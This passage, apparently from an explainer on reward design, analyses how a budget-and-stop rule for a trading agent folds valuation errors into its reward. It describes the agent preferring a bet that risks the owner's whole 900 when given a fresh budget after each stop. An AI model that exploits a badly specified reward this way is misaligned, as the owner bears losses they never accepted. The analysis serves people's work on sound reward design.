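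But the rule makes every valuation error part of the reward. If the owner counts only cash, the agent loses 400 points for buying 400 of good stock, and if the owner counts expected sales, it gains 200 before selling anything. The rule doesn't make the agent cautious either. If it got a fresh budget after each stop, it would value an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing the whole 900 at 450 points and the safe project at 420, so it would choose the bet. The bet has a higher average profit, but an owner who can't afford to lose the 900 would have to forbid it separately, because a stop at 840 takes effect only after the money is gone.
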